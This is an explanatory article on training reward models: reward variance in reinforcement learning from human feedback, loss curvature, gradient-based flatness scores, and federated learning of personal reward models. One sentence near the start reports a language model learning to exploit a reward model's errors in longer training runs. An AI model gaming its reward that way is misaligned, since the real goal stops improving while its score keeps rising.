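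Accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated negatively with both, at −0.76 and −0.28. This doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and Razin and colleagues had deliberately included a perfectly accurate one with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in the true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance predicted speed rather than the final result. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

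Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four publicly available reward models, and no single reward model raised the true reward most for every language model. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

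The 2024 experiments show more directly that the plateau comes from the objective rather than the model. Razin and colleagues used image and text classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the gradient exactly, which removes the usual problem that a model may never sample a good answer. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then fine-tuned it towards a single label, which for some examples was not among the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training, which shows the model the correct label, quickly reached the maximum on all of them. Razin and colleagues also proved that, for a linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², where s is the starting standard deviation of the reward. Supervised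 training needs time proportional to at most log(1/s). At s = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 10,000 and 4.6.

The same pattern appeared in text generation. Three of the seven datasets in the GRUE benchmark had many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no variance. In two of these, answering questions about stories and describing tables, the correlation between the starting standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training.

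Neither larger learning rates nor Adam helped. Both rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with low variance still contribute almost nothing relative to the others. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning did help. On the story questions, a phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase.

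The pairwise loss of a reward model behaves like the supervised loss in this respect, since confidently wrong pairs keep nearly their full weight in the gradient. But small reward margins may be a drawback when the reward model is used to train a language model. The language model learns slowly when reward gaps are small relative to the overall scale of the scores, and in 2025 Razin and colleagues suggested training reward models towards larger margins as a possible remedy. A reward model near the decision boundary may therefore be quick to correct but a poor choice for training a language model until it is corrected.

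### How the margin affects curvature

Kim and colleagues attribute the flatness of their best initialization to its small margins. They write that near the boundary the gradient of −log σ(m) "changes slowly", while at average margins of 16 or more "a single step distorts the gradient". They don't derive this from the loss, and the derivation and conclusions that follow are not theirs.

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the loss on one pair. For N pairs, differentiating twice gives

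H = (1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ''(mᵢ) ∇mᵢ∇mᵢᵀ + ℓ'(mᵢ) ∇²mᵢ ]

The first term comes from the shape of the loss function. The second comes from the network, because ∇²m describes how ∇m changes as the parameters move. The first derivative ℓ' is the gradient weight with a minus sign, −σ(−m), and differentiating it gives

ℓ''(m) = σ(m)σ(−m)

The second derivative ℓ'' is largest at m = 0, where it equals 0.25, and falls towards zero on both sides. So if ∇m is the same size everywhere, the loss function contributes the most curvature at the decision boundary.

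Predictability depends on relative change, so it is also worth dividing by the gradient weight σ(−m). When the margin rises by a small amount, the weight falls by a fraction σ(m) per unit of margin:

| Margin m | Gradient weight σ(−m) | ℓ''(m) | Relative change per unit of margin, σ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −27.02 | 1.00 | 0.000000000002 | 0.000000000002 |
| −2.34 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
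| +2.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| +27.90 | 0.0000000000008 | 0.0000000000008 | 1.00 |

For wrongly ranked pairs, this contradicts Kim and colleagues' explanation, because the loss function's contribution to the gradient is steadiest where the model is most confidently wrong. A pair that moves from −2.34 to the boundary loses 45% of its weight, while a pair that starts at −27.02 keeps nearly all of its weight for most of the distance.

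The explanation works better for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a margin of +27.90, a step that lowers the margin by 1 multiplies the weight by about 2.7, but the weight is so small that a single wrong pair in the batch would outweigh billions of such pairs. The explanation could therefore hold for a user whose training pairs the model ranks almost perfectly, but not for the user whose model needs correction because it ranks many pairs confidently wrong.

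Yet Kim and colleagues found less flatness in the model with larger margins. Their gradient quotient, which measures the relative change in the gradient after one step, was 0.72 for the model with an average margin of −27.02 on its wrong pairs and 0.10 for the model with an average of −2.34. This may be because they averaged the quotient over all users. The first model was trained mostly on users with one taste, and those users' pairs were already mostly correct. Their gradients had nearly vanished, which could have raised the average even if the gradients were stable for users whose pairs were wrong.

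Another hypothesis is that models with large margins also have a large ‖∇m‖, because training that pushes rewards far apart may make the rewards more sensitive to the parameters. Suppose this training multiplied every margin, along with ∇m and ∇²m, by a factor k. For confidently wrong pairs, the loss function adds almost no curvature, but the network's own term remains, so one plain gradient step would change the gradient by k times as large a fraction as before. For pairs still close to the boundary, the factor would be k², because the first term of the Hessian contains ∇m twice. The large margins and the high curvature would then have a common cause, rather than the margins producing the curvature through the loss function.

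The average margins of the two models' wrong pairs differ by a factor of about 11.5 and the models' gradient quotients by a factor of about 7, so the hypothesis gives the right order of magnitude, though two models provide only weak support. There is also reason to doubt that ∇m grew in full proportion to the margins. Under AdamW, scaling the margins and ∇m together leaves the number of steps to the boundary unchanged, but ten steps left nearly all the wrong pairs of the more committed model uncorrected. Either ∇m grew by less than the margins did, or successive steps partly cancelled. Kim and colleagues don't report ‖∇m‖ at each starting point or the gradient's change separately for majority and minority users, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

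## Scores that measure flatness and correctability from gradients

The full Hessian of a neural network is usually too large to compute. Even a LoRA adapter with 16,000 trainable parameters has a Hessian with 256 million entries. But measuring how much curvature affects one gradient step only requires computing the gradient before and after the step.

### The gradient quotient

The *gradient quotient* (GQ) is the average relative change of the gradient's components after one plain gradient step. The procedure is:

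1. Compute the gradient g at the initialization θ.
2. Take one step, to θ − ηg.
3. Compute the gradient there, on the same examples.
4. Divide each new component by the old one and subtract 1.
5. Average the absolute values.

With P parameters, this gives

GQ = (1/P) Σᵢ |gᵢ(θ − ηg) / gᵢ(θ) − 1|

For the earlier loss ½(x² + 10y²) at x = y = 1 with η = 0.1, the gradient is (1, 10). The step leads to x = 0.9 and y = 0, where the gradient is (0.9, 0). The first component has changed by 10% and the second by 100%, so GQ is 0.55.

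The step moves the parameters by −ηg, so the gradient changes by about −ηHg. Substituting this into the formula gives

GQ ≈ (η/P) Σᵢ |(Hg)ᵢ / gᵢ|

The Hessian in the example is diagonal, with entries 1 and 10, so GQ is exactly η times the average curvature, or 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55.

The score comes from Dauphin and Schoenholz (2019), in *MetaInit*, who illustrated it with four pairs of gradients:

| Gradient before the step | Gradient after | Relative changes | GQ |
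|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 and 2 | 1 |

A gradient component that doubles adds as much to GQ as one that falls to zero, although doubling speeds up the next step and falling to zero stops it. In the worked example, y reached its minimum in a single step, the best possible outcome, and contributed ten times as much to GQ as x did.

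Dauphin and Schoenholz also related GQ to the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions. GQ is low if the eigenvalues are close to zero, or if the gradient points mostly along directions with near-zero eigenvalues. A sharply curved direction therefore barely raises GQ if the gradient has almost no component along it.

### From choosing initial weights to comparing trained models

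MetaInit is a method for choosing a network's initial weights. Dauphin and Schoenholz reasoned that gradient descent ignores curvature, so it should work best from a point where the loss is nearly linear. Their algorithm adjusts the overall size of each weight matrix to minimize GQ, by default for 500 steps. It uses random inputs and labels, so the result hardly depends on the task.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with networks that lacked the normalization layers that usually stabilize training:

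| Network | GQ before tuning | Test error | GQ after tuning | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 28 layers | 1.00 | 90.0% | 0.54 | 3.7% |
| Residual, 202 layers | 2.72 | 6.7% | 0.53 | 3.8% |
| Residual, 28 layers | 0.87 | 3.2% | 0.45 | 2.9% |

Lowering GQ helped each network and enabled the plain one, which had been at chance, to learn. In a separate five-epoch run, a residual network learned faster from tuned weights than from untuned ones. But the untuned scores don't rank the networks by how well they trained. The network with the highest untuned GQ reached 6.7% error, while the one with a GQ of 1.00 learned nothing.

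*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) applied MetaInit to networks that learn several tasks in sequence, again to set the weights before training. Kim and colleagues instead compute the quotient on models that have already been trained, using each user's real labels, and they don't minimize it. They take the step with the gradient of all trainable LoRA parameters, average the relative changes within each of the model's 24 layers, then average the results over users.

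The evidence for GQ is weaker in this new use. Dauphin and Schoenholz lowered GQ in a given network and found that the network trained better, although resizing the weights also changed the size of the gradients. Kim and colleagues compared a few models that differed in training data, margins and probably much else besides GQ.

### What can distort the quotient

GQ is proportional to the learning rate. At η = 0.01, the worked example gives 0.055 instead of 0.55, with no change in the loss. Dauphin and Schoenholz treated the learning rate as a trivial scaling factor and set it to 1. Multiplying the loss by ten also multiplies GQ by about ten, even though AdamW would take the same steps.

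Gradient components near zero can dominate the average in GQ. Suppose 999 of a gradient's 1,000 components equal 1 and change by 1%, while the last rises from 0.00001 to 0.01001. The last component changes by 1,000 times its original value, which raises GQ from 0.01 to about 1.01. Dividing the length of the change in the gradient by the length of the original gradient would still give 0.01. Dauphin and Schoenholz add a small damping constant to each denominator, with the same sign as the component. Their default of 0.00001 lowers GQ in this example only to 0.51.

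This makes it hard to infer curvature from a given GQ. If Kim and colleagues computed the score at their fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001, the value of 0.72 for their more committed model means that |(Hg)ᵢ/gᵢ| averaged about 72,000. Strong curvature could produce that average, but so could a minority of tiny gradient components. Rounding errors could add to it, because Kim and colleagues ran their models partly in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. The extreme case is a freshly initialized LoRA adapter, where the gradient of the A matrix is exactly zero, so GQ without damping is undefined.

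Because of damping, a high GQ can reflect a plateau rather than high curvature. When the whole gradient vanishes, each ratio is zero divided by the damping constant, and subtracting 1 gives a relative change of magnitude 1. Dauphin and Schoenholz wanted this behaviour, since otherwise their algorithm could have lowered GQ by making the gradient vanish. The plain network in their experiment had a GQ of 1.00 because its gradient had vanished.

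As suggested earlier, users with vanished gradients may have raised the average GQ of Kim and colleagues' committed model. The Hessian nearly vanishes for these users too, so their GQ would be close to 0 without damping and close to 1 with it. The published formula has no damping term, but the suggestion could still hold if the code used damping or if rounding errors dominated the tiny gradients.

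The quotient also describes a plain gradient step, but Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW. In the worked example, AdamW's first step leads to x = y = 0.9, where both components of the gradient have changed by 10%. The same starting point scores 0.1 with AdamW and 0.55 with a plain step.

### Headroom

A stable gradient is useful only if it points in the right direction. To measure direction, Kim and colleagues introduced *headroom*, the first-order change that one training step makes to the margin of a held-out example:

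headroom = −η⟨∇m, g⟩

Here g is the gradient of the loss on all of a user's training pairs, and ∇m is the gradient of the margin on a test pair from the same user. The formula follows because a gradient step moves the parameters by −ηg, which changes the margin by about ⟨∇m, −ηg⟩. Writing g as a sum over the training pairs gives the earlier sum for Δmᵢ.

Headroom is positive when the step raises the margin. Kim and colleagues compute headroom for every test pair and report the average and the share of positive values, separately for the correction set and the retention set. The average is proportional to the learning rate η, but the share doesn't depend on η, which changes the size of each headroom value but not its sign. Rescaling the rewards can change both numbers because it changes the relative weights of the training pairs, and therefore the direction of g.

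Neither number is enough to tell whether a pair will reach the decision boundary. Suppose ∇m = (1, 2), g = (−0.5, 0.1) and η = 0.1. The inner product is −0.3, so headroom is +0.03. If every step raises the margin by 0.03, a pair with a margin of −0.2 crosses the boundary on the seventh step, while a pair at −2.34 needs 78 steps. Both count equally towards the share with positive headroom. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one starting point had positive headroom on nearly all its wrong pairs, but ten steps corrected almost none of them. Dividing |m| by headroom would give a rough estimate of how many steps each wrong pair needs.

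Negative headroom may be harmless for pairs the model already ranks correctly. A pair with a margin of +27.9 that loses 0.5 per step still has a margin of +22.9 after ten steps.

AdamW can even reverse the sign of the margin change. Its first step uses only the signs of g, so in the example it moves the first parameter up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.1. The margin changes by 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.1, which moves the pair away from the boundary even though headroom is positive.

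A developer could avoid this mismatch by taking the actual AdamW step and measuring the margins again. This also takes less compute, because headroom needs a separate gradient for every test pair, while measuring a margin only requires running the model. However, one step at a learning rate of 0.00001 may change a margin by less than the rounding error. Both approaches need some of the user's labelled pairs to be kept out of training. Kim and colleagues set aside 50 per user for testing.

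### Other measures of sharpness

GQ and headroom both depend on the gradient of a particular user's loss. Most other work on flatness uses scores that describe the surroundings of a point in all directions:

| Score | Formula | Cost on a large model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | largest vᵀHv over all vectors v of length 1 | many Hessian–vector products | every other direction, and whether training moves along the steepest one |
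| Hessian trace | sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, or of its eigenvalues | several Hessian–vector products | how the curvature is distributed, since positive and negative values cancel |
| Loss increase under random noise ε | average of L(θ + ε) − L(θ) | running the model several times, with no gradients | the direction of training |

For the loss ½(x² + 10y²), the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 10 and the trace is 11. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added to each parameter raises the loss by 0.055 on average. These three scores don't depend on which parameter needs correcting, but if y is already 0, training moves only along x, where the curvature is 1.

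A Hessian–vector product gives Hv for a vector v without building H. Software computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v and differentiates the result, which requires an amount of computation comparable to that of a gradient. To find the largest eigenvalue, one repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H and rescales it until it settles on the direction of largest absolute curvature. Averaging zᵀHz over random vectors z whose entries are +1 or −1 estimates the trace, because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average.

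With a large model, each product requires differentiating twice through the whole network, and the estimate may need a lot of data. Dauphin and Schoenholz had to use batches of 4,096 examples to estimate GQ well for ResNet-50, an image classifier much smaller than current language models. LoRA shortens the vectors, but computing each product still requires differentiating through the full network.

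Random noise is cheaper because it needs no derivatives. If ε has standard deviation σ in every component, the first-order change in loss averages to zero and the second-order change gives

average of L(θ + ε) − L(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

where Tr(H) is the trace. So for small σ, the noise score is an estimate of the trace. On average, only 1/P of the noise's squared length lies along any given direction, including the gradient. With a million parameters, the score contains almost no information about the path that correction will take.

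Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue but consider it infeasible to compute for large models. They instead add noise with σ = 0.00001 to all the parameters and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, and average it over about 4,000 text samples, with ten draws of noise for each batch.

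To check the substitute, they also computed the largest eigenvalue for Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million parameters, at several points during its pretraining. The two measures followed each other closely, which supports using the substitute to compare stages of one model's training. They then applied it to models with up to 8 billion parameters, more than 500 times the size of Pythia-14m, so the evidence for larger models is indirect.

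The divergence also doesn't have to agree with the largest eigenvalue. For small noise, it is proportional to the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to the parameters and has no direct connection to that eigenvalue. The two rose and fell together in Pythia-14m, but elsewhere many moderate curvatures could grow while the largest stayed the same. The divergence also needs no labels, so it gives the same value for two users with opposite tastes.

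Some evidence suggests that noise scores help predict the results of fine-tuning. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final test score after LoRA fine-tuning from 24 features of the dataset and of a 100-step trial run. Across more than 1,300 runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, flatness under perturbation and the stability of the training loss were the two most influential features. However, the paper didn't predict correction speed. The trial run also depends on the dataset and learning rate, so the result doesn't isolate a property of the starting model.

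### One function, several flatness scores

A network can compute the same function with different parameter values. Switching between such values is called *reparameterization*, and it can change every flatness score described so far.

LoRA provides a simple case. Multiplying B by c while dividing A by c leaves the sum of the frozen matrix W₀ and the product BA unchanged:

W₀ + (cB)(A/c) = W₀ + BA

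Rescaling does change the gradients. If D is the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined matrix, the gradient for B is DAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀD. Rescaling therefore divides the gradient for B by c and multiplies the gradient for A by c. It also divides the curvature along B by c² and multiplies the curvature along A by c².

Shrink the matrices to single numbers and let the margin be m = −3 + ba. The values b = a = 1 give a margin of −2, as do b = 10 and a = 0.1. Training on this one pair with plain gradient descent at η = 0.1, and taking an identical pair as the held-out example for headroom, gives:

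| | b = 1, a = 1 | b = 10, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | −2 | −2 |
| Hessian trace | 0.21 | 10.5 |
| GQ | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Headroom | 0.18 | 8.8 |
| Margin after one step | −1.8 | +6.8 |
| Steps to correct the pair | 8 | 1 |

The two models give identical rewards, but the sharper one is corrected eight times as fast. Its margin is far more sensitive to a, which raises both the curvature and the effect of a step. GQ is high because a single step corrects the pair and nearly eliminates its gradient. Headroom predicts the first step well in both cases.

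AdamW narrows the gap, but the first model still takes about eight steps and the second takes two. The sharper model's advantage also depends on there being only one pair, since with many pairs a jump of 8.8 in one margin could reverse rankings that were right. The example shows that GQ can rank two starting points in the wrong order when their parameters are scaled differently, not that sharp models are generally easier to correct. A comparison is therefore safer if the norms of A and B are similar.

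*Relative flatness* is meant to remove this dependence by multiplying curvature by the size of the weights. In the LoRA example, we can multiply each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of its parameter. Curvature along a is proportional to b², so the product depends only on a²b², which rescaling doesn't change. The adjusted trace is 0.21 for both models.

In practice, researchers often replace relative flatness with an upper bound that is easier to compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that one such bound still gives different scores to identical predictors. It applies to the last layer of a classifier, whose weight matrix W has one row per class. If h is the network's internal representation of an input and p the list of class probabilities, the bound is

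‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the class scores by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they don't change, and neither does the exact relative flatness. But ‖W‖² can become arbitrarily large.

With two classes, h = 1 and rows of −1 and +1, the exact value and the bound are both 0.42. Adding the same number to both rows doesn't change the predictions, but it raises the bound to 0.84 for rows of 0 and 2, and to about 51 for rows of 10 and 12. Setting one class's row to zero, as in the 0 and 2 case, is a common convention, and Opazo proved that it doubles the bound on average over the choice of class. Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the bound removes the ambiguity.

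The flaw also affects training, because some researchers add the bound to the loss as a penalty to encourage flatness. In 45 paired tests on small algorithmic tasks and image classifiers, Opazo gave identical predictors different row shifts and trained each for one step. Their predictions diverged when the penalty used the original bound and stayed aligned when it used the corrected one.

Shifting both rows of a frozen output layer by the same vector does not change GQ on LoRA parameters. Kim and colleagues' reward model outputs one number for each of the two responses, and the loss uses only the difference. The shift leaves this margin the same for every value of the LoRA parameters, so the gradients do not change either. However, GQ is not invariant to the rescaling of A and B.

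Opazo also found that curvature can contribute less to a loss change than the first-order term, which depends on the gradient. Individual examples can have large gradients at a minimum of the training loss, even though these gradients average to zero. A published robustness guarantee had dropped the first-order term because of that zero average. On five image classifiers, Opazo moved the internal representation of each test image by 0.1% of its length in the direction that raised its loss fastest. The first-order term was typically about ten times the curvature bound. Perturbing a representation differs from training the parameters, but the first-order effect dominates in both cases when the step is small enough, and headroom measures that effect directly.

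Invariance to reparameterization is desirable when flatness is meant to describe the function a model computes, as in research on generalization. Correction speed also depends on how that function is parameterized, because gradient descent and AdamW update the parameters. A score that gives both LoRA models in the example the same value can't predict that one needs eight steps and the other needs one.

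## A federated reward-model experiment and its accuracy results

To find out which initializations are quick to correct, Kim and colleagues simulated users whose tastes they controlled. They collected 52,000 prompts and had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each. Half of the prompts got an elementary answer and an expert one, and the other half got a humorous answer and one without humor.

Forty simulated users, called clients in federated learning, each received 650 pairs of each kind. Of each user's 1,300 pairs, 1,200 were for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. Each user preferred either elementary or expert answers, and either humorous or non-humorous ones, which gave four preference groups. A user's group determined which answer in a pair counted as preferred, so no person labelled these pairs.

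The reward model was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, trained through LoRA. It takes the prompt and both answers as input together and outputs one number for each answer, unlike an ordinary reward model. This design comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, who call it a binary selector and chose it because it needs less computation on users' devices. Kim and colleagues treat its two outputs as rewards. The model can compare the two answers' styles directly, so a model that scores each answer alone might be harder to correct.

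### Federated averaging

Comparisons between answers can reveal a lot about a person, and many users would rather not upload them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced *federated averaging*, or FedAvg, the federated learning method that Kim and colleagues used. It repeats four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to a random sample of clients.
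2. Each client trains it for several steps on local data.
3. The clients send back their changed parameters, but not their data.
4. The server averages these parameters, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the next shared model.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a network much worse than either. McMahan and colleagues saw this with two digit classifiers trained from different random starting values. When the two classifiers started from the same values and trained on different images, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either one. FedAvg relies on this effect and starts all the clients in a round from the same model.

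Kim and colleagues ran 200 rounds, with five clients per round and 30 local steps per client. They compared three initializations:

- The averaged model came from FedAvg.
- The pooled model came from ordinary training on everyone's data in one place, so a batch could contain opposite preferences.
- The group models came from pooled training within each true preference group, and each user started from their own group's model. Developers could not normally do this, because they don't know the groups.

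An earlier version of the experiment appears in Kim's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*. In that version, the pooled model trained on batches five times as large, so one step used as much data as one step on five clients combined.

### Results with equal groups

With ten users in each group, average accuracy on the test pairs was:

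| Initialization | Before local training | After ten local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged model | 50.40% | 93.45% |
| Pooled model | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| Group models | 92.20% | 91.45% |

Two of the models start near 50% because users are split evenly on each style axis. A model with no information about which user a pair comes from will therefore be right about half the time on average, whatever it has learned. After ten local steps, the averaged model led the pooled one by more than 40 percentage points and the group models by 2 points, or 40 of the 2,000 test pairs.

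At the start, the averaged model leaned towards expertise and humor. It scored about 20% for users who wanted elementary answers without humor and about 80% for users who wanted humorous expert answers. In Kim's earlier run, it scored above 60% for both humorous groups and below 40% for the other two, which suggests a lean towards humor only. Some lean is hard to avoid, because each round averages five clients and an odd number can't split evenly between two sides. After about ten steps, accuracy was still above 90% in every group.

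All 40 users had also helped to train the shared model. Each took part in about 25 of the 200 rounds, going through their training pairs about ten times, and the local steps then reused those pairs. The test pairs were new, but the experiment doesn't show how fast the model adapts to a user who didn't help train it.

### Why averaging might help

Kim and colleagues distinguish between detecting a style difference and preferring one style. Everyone's data requires the model to tell a humorous answer from a serious one, so averaging reinforces that ability. But users disagree about which answer is better, so the changes that favor humor offset those that favor seriousness. The averaged model can therefore detect the difference without strongly preferring either style, which is the case described earlier where a few labels are enough.

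A two-parameter model, which is not from the paper, illustrates how this could work. In it, v measures how strongly the network registers humor, and the sign of w determines whether the network rewards or penalizes it. The reward margin is wv for a user who likes humor and −wv for one who doesn't. Training starts at v = 1 and w = 0 and uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2.

After one local step, w is +0.1 for the first user and −0.1 for the second, while v hasn't changed. Averaging the two copies gives back the starting point, so the shared model has learned nothing. After ten local steps, w is +0.84 for one user and −0.84 for the other, but v has risen to 1.28 for both, so the average has w = 0 and v = 1.28. Once w has moved toward each user's preference, detecting humor better helps both copies, so v rises in both. If the two users' pairs are instead in the same batch,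 their gradients cancel at every step and neither w nor v changes.

In *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result for linear regression where the clients' correct answers differ but all depend on the same few features of the data. FedAvg finds those features exponentially fast with two or more local steps per round but fails with one. The proof assumes exact gradients and a suitable starting point. It also assumes that the clients' tasks differ enough to involve all the shared features, which makes disagreement between clients useful.

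Collins and colleagues also trained an image classifier on clients that each had images from only five of the 100 classes. When they fine-tuned it on a new dataset, its early layers changed much less than those of a classifier trained with one local step per round. This suggests that the early layers had already learned features useful for the new dataset.

Kim and colleagues' ablation fits this account. They used 1, 5, 15 and 30 local steps per round and compared the averaged model with a pooled one. The two had similar accuracy before correction, but the averaged model's advantage after ten correction steps grew with the number of local steps per round. In the dissertation, Kim measured accuracy after 80 correction steps and found that the two methods performed similarly when clients took one step per round.

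Reducing the learning rate tenfold largely removed the advantage. The two-number model also predicts this, because ten local steps then raise v by only about 0.004, compared with 0.28 at the original rate. The users' copies have to move apart before averaging can preserve what they have in common.

The two-number model predicts that pooled training leaves the model undecided, but the real pooled model had large margins on test pairs while ranking only half of them correctly. Memorization is one possible reason. The 40 users had 650 pairs each per axis, which adds up to the 26,000 prompts available, so each prompt probably belonged to one user and had no contradictory label. A pooled model could then lower its loss by memorizing which style won on each prompt, which would leave it confident but no better than chance on new prompts. If so, the pooled model was slow to correct both because it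 had memorized its training pairs and because its batches mixed opposite preferences.

### Results with unequal groups

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes so that three quarters of the users preferred elementary answers. Kim's dissertation tested a different imbalance:

| Preference group | Equal groups | Kim and colleagues' imbalance | Kim's imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, humorous | 10 | 15 | 5 |
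| Elementary, not humorous | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Expert, humorous | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Expert, not humorous | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With an elementary majority, the averaged model's accuracy was 61.80% before correction and 61.75% after ten steps. The pooled model's accuracy was similar, going from 59.85% to 60.50%, while the group models stayed near 92%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to incomplete cancellation. The majority's changes outweigh the minority's, so the shared model strongly favors elementary answers, and ten steps aren't enough to move the minority's pairs back across the decision boundary.

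To test this, they changed only how the server chose clients. Each round now included one client from every group and a fifth client chosen at random from all 40. Accuracy started at 54.95% and reached 92.35% after ten steps, with every group above 90%. So sampling the groups more evenly was enough to reach this accuracy without changing the users' data or the averaging method.

The starting accuracy of 61.80% is consistent with a model that sided with the majority. Always favoring elementary answers would be right on 75% of the elementary–expert pairs, and any fixed preference about humor would be right on 50% of the rest, which averages 62.5%. The dissertation also suggests that a majority on one axis matters more than unequal group sizes. Kim's unequal groups still had 20 users on each side of both axes, and the averaged model remained the best starting point.

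But the averaged model also favored humorous answers, even though the users were evenly split on humor. Its starting accuracy was 98% for the elementary and humorous group and near 10% for the expert and non-humorous group. These scores are only possible if it favored the humorous answer on nearly all the humor pairs. The majority preference for elementary answers can't have caused this directly. It may have carried over to humorous answers, perhaps because both use informal language, or the choice of clients in this run may have skewed the model toward humor.

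### Finding the groups

A developer who doesn't know the groups can't sample them evenly. Kim and colleagues therefore propose FedGD, which spends half of the training rounds discovering groups and the other half training a shared model. With 400 rounds and four groups, it works as follows:

1. The server creates four models, called experts, and a reference model, and assigns each user to an expert at random.
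2. In each round, the server samples five clients so that every current group is equally likely to be represented. Each client trains its group's expert for 30 steps.
3. The server moves each expert 60% of the way towards the average of the models its users have returned since the last reassignment. The reference model becomes the plain average of the models returned in that round.
4. Every 20 rounds, each user tests all four experts on the 50 validation pairs and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets every expert to the reference model, so that none keeps what it learned from its previous users.
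5. After 200 rounds, the server assigns the users one last time, fixes the groups and discards all five models.
6. The server trains a new model from scratch for 200 rounds, sampling the groups evenly. It averages the returned models within each group first, then gives each group equal weight.
7. Each user fine-tunes the result on their own pairs.

Random groups contain slightly different mixtures of tastes, so their experts learn slightly different preferences. Users then join the expert that best matches their tastes, which makes the next groups more uniform. The assignments settled by about round 100 with unequal groups and round 140 with equal ones.

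In the imbalanced experiment, FedGD recovered the four true groups exactly. From then on it worked the same way as sampling from known groups, so its 92.35% accuracy after ten steps doesn't independently confirm that method's identical result.

Discarding the reference model and starting afresh, instead of continuing from it, raised accuracy after ten steps from 91.00% to 92.35% with unequal groups, and from 87.95% to 94.55% with equal ones. Kim and colleagues think the reference model had absorbed biases from the early, unreliable groups. The equal groups took longer to settle, which would explain why the gain was larger there.

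Finding the right number of user groups mattered little for accuracy. With two experts, FedGD separated users only by whether they preferred elementary or expert answers, and reached 91.00% accuracy after ten steps. With three experts, it separated the two groups that preferred elementary answers but merged the two that preferred expert answers, and reached 92.80%.

The result with three experts is surprising because the sampling was still uneven. Two of the three groups wanted elementary answers, so that side had twice the weight of the other. Plain averaging gave the elementary side three times the weight and made no progress in ten steps. Either the imbalance becomes too large somewhere between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, or plain averaging failed partly because of the particular run.

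### Longer training

Most of the main comparison used 400 rounds, although FedGD trained its final model for only 200 of them. The comparison also included three other methods. Local training starts each user from a language model with no preference training. FedBiscuit, from Wu and colleagues, groups users by validation loss and trains a separate model for each group. Soft-FL gives each user a weighted mixture of several shared models.

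| Method | Equal groups: start | 10 steps | 80 steps | Unequal groups: start | 10 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 49.20% | 49.95% | 58.05% | 50.25% | 51.30% | 58.70% |
| Pooled model | 51.80% | 53.70% | 55.40% | 56.00% | 56.90% | 62.60% |
| Group models | 92.10% | 92.15% | 91.60% | 92.30% | 91.70% | 91.60% |
| FedAvg | 50.35% | 92.45% | 94.70% | 55.60% | 90.55% | 93.80% |
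| FedBiscuit | 68.80% | 66.90% | 71.45% | 78.45% | 77.85% | 80.80% |
| Soft-FL | 51.70% | 62.40% | 71.30% | 56.50% | 75.95% | 86.20% |
| FedGD | 49.15% | 94.55% | 94.30% | 54.95% | 92.35% | 93.75% |

With unequal groups, doubling the number of rounds raised plain averaging's accuracy after ten steps from 61.75% to 90.55%. FedGD's benefit is still mainly speed. It was 1.8 points ahead after ten steps, but the two methods were level after 80. With equal groups, FedGD led by 2.1 points after ten steps and trailed by 0.4 after 80.

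Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows shared training but doesn't prevent it. The cancellation account doesn't obviously predict this, since the elementary side had the same majority in every round. Gradient weights may explain it. Once the majority's pairs have large positive margins, their gradients almost vanish and those users return the model nearly unchanged, while minority users' updates remain at full strength. The shared model could then drift back towards the boundary. Alternatively, the model may have been swinging from side to side, and round 200 happened to come at a bad point in the swing. Kim and colleagues used a single random seed for the 400-round comparison and don't report how much results varied between runs for the 200-round one, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

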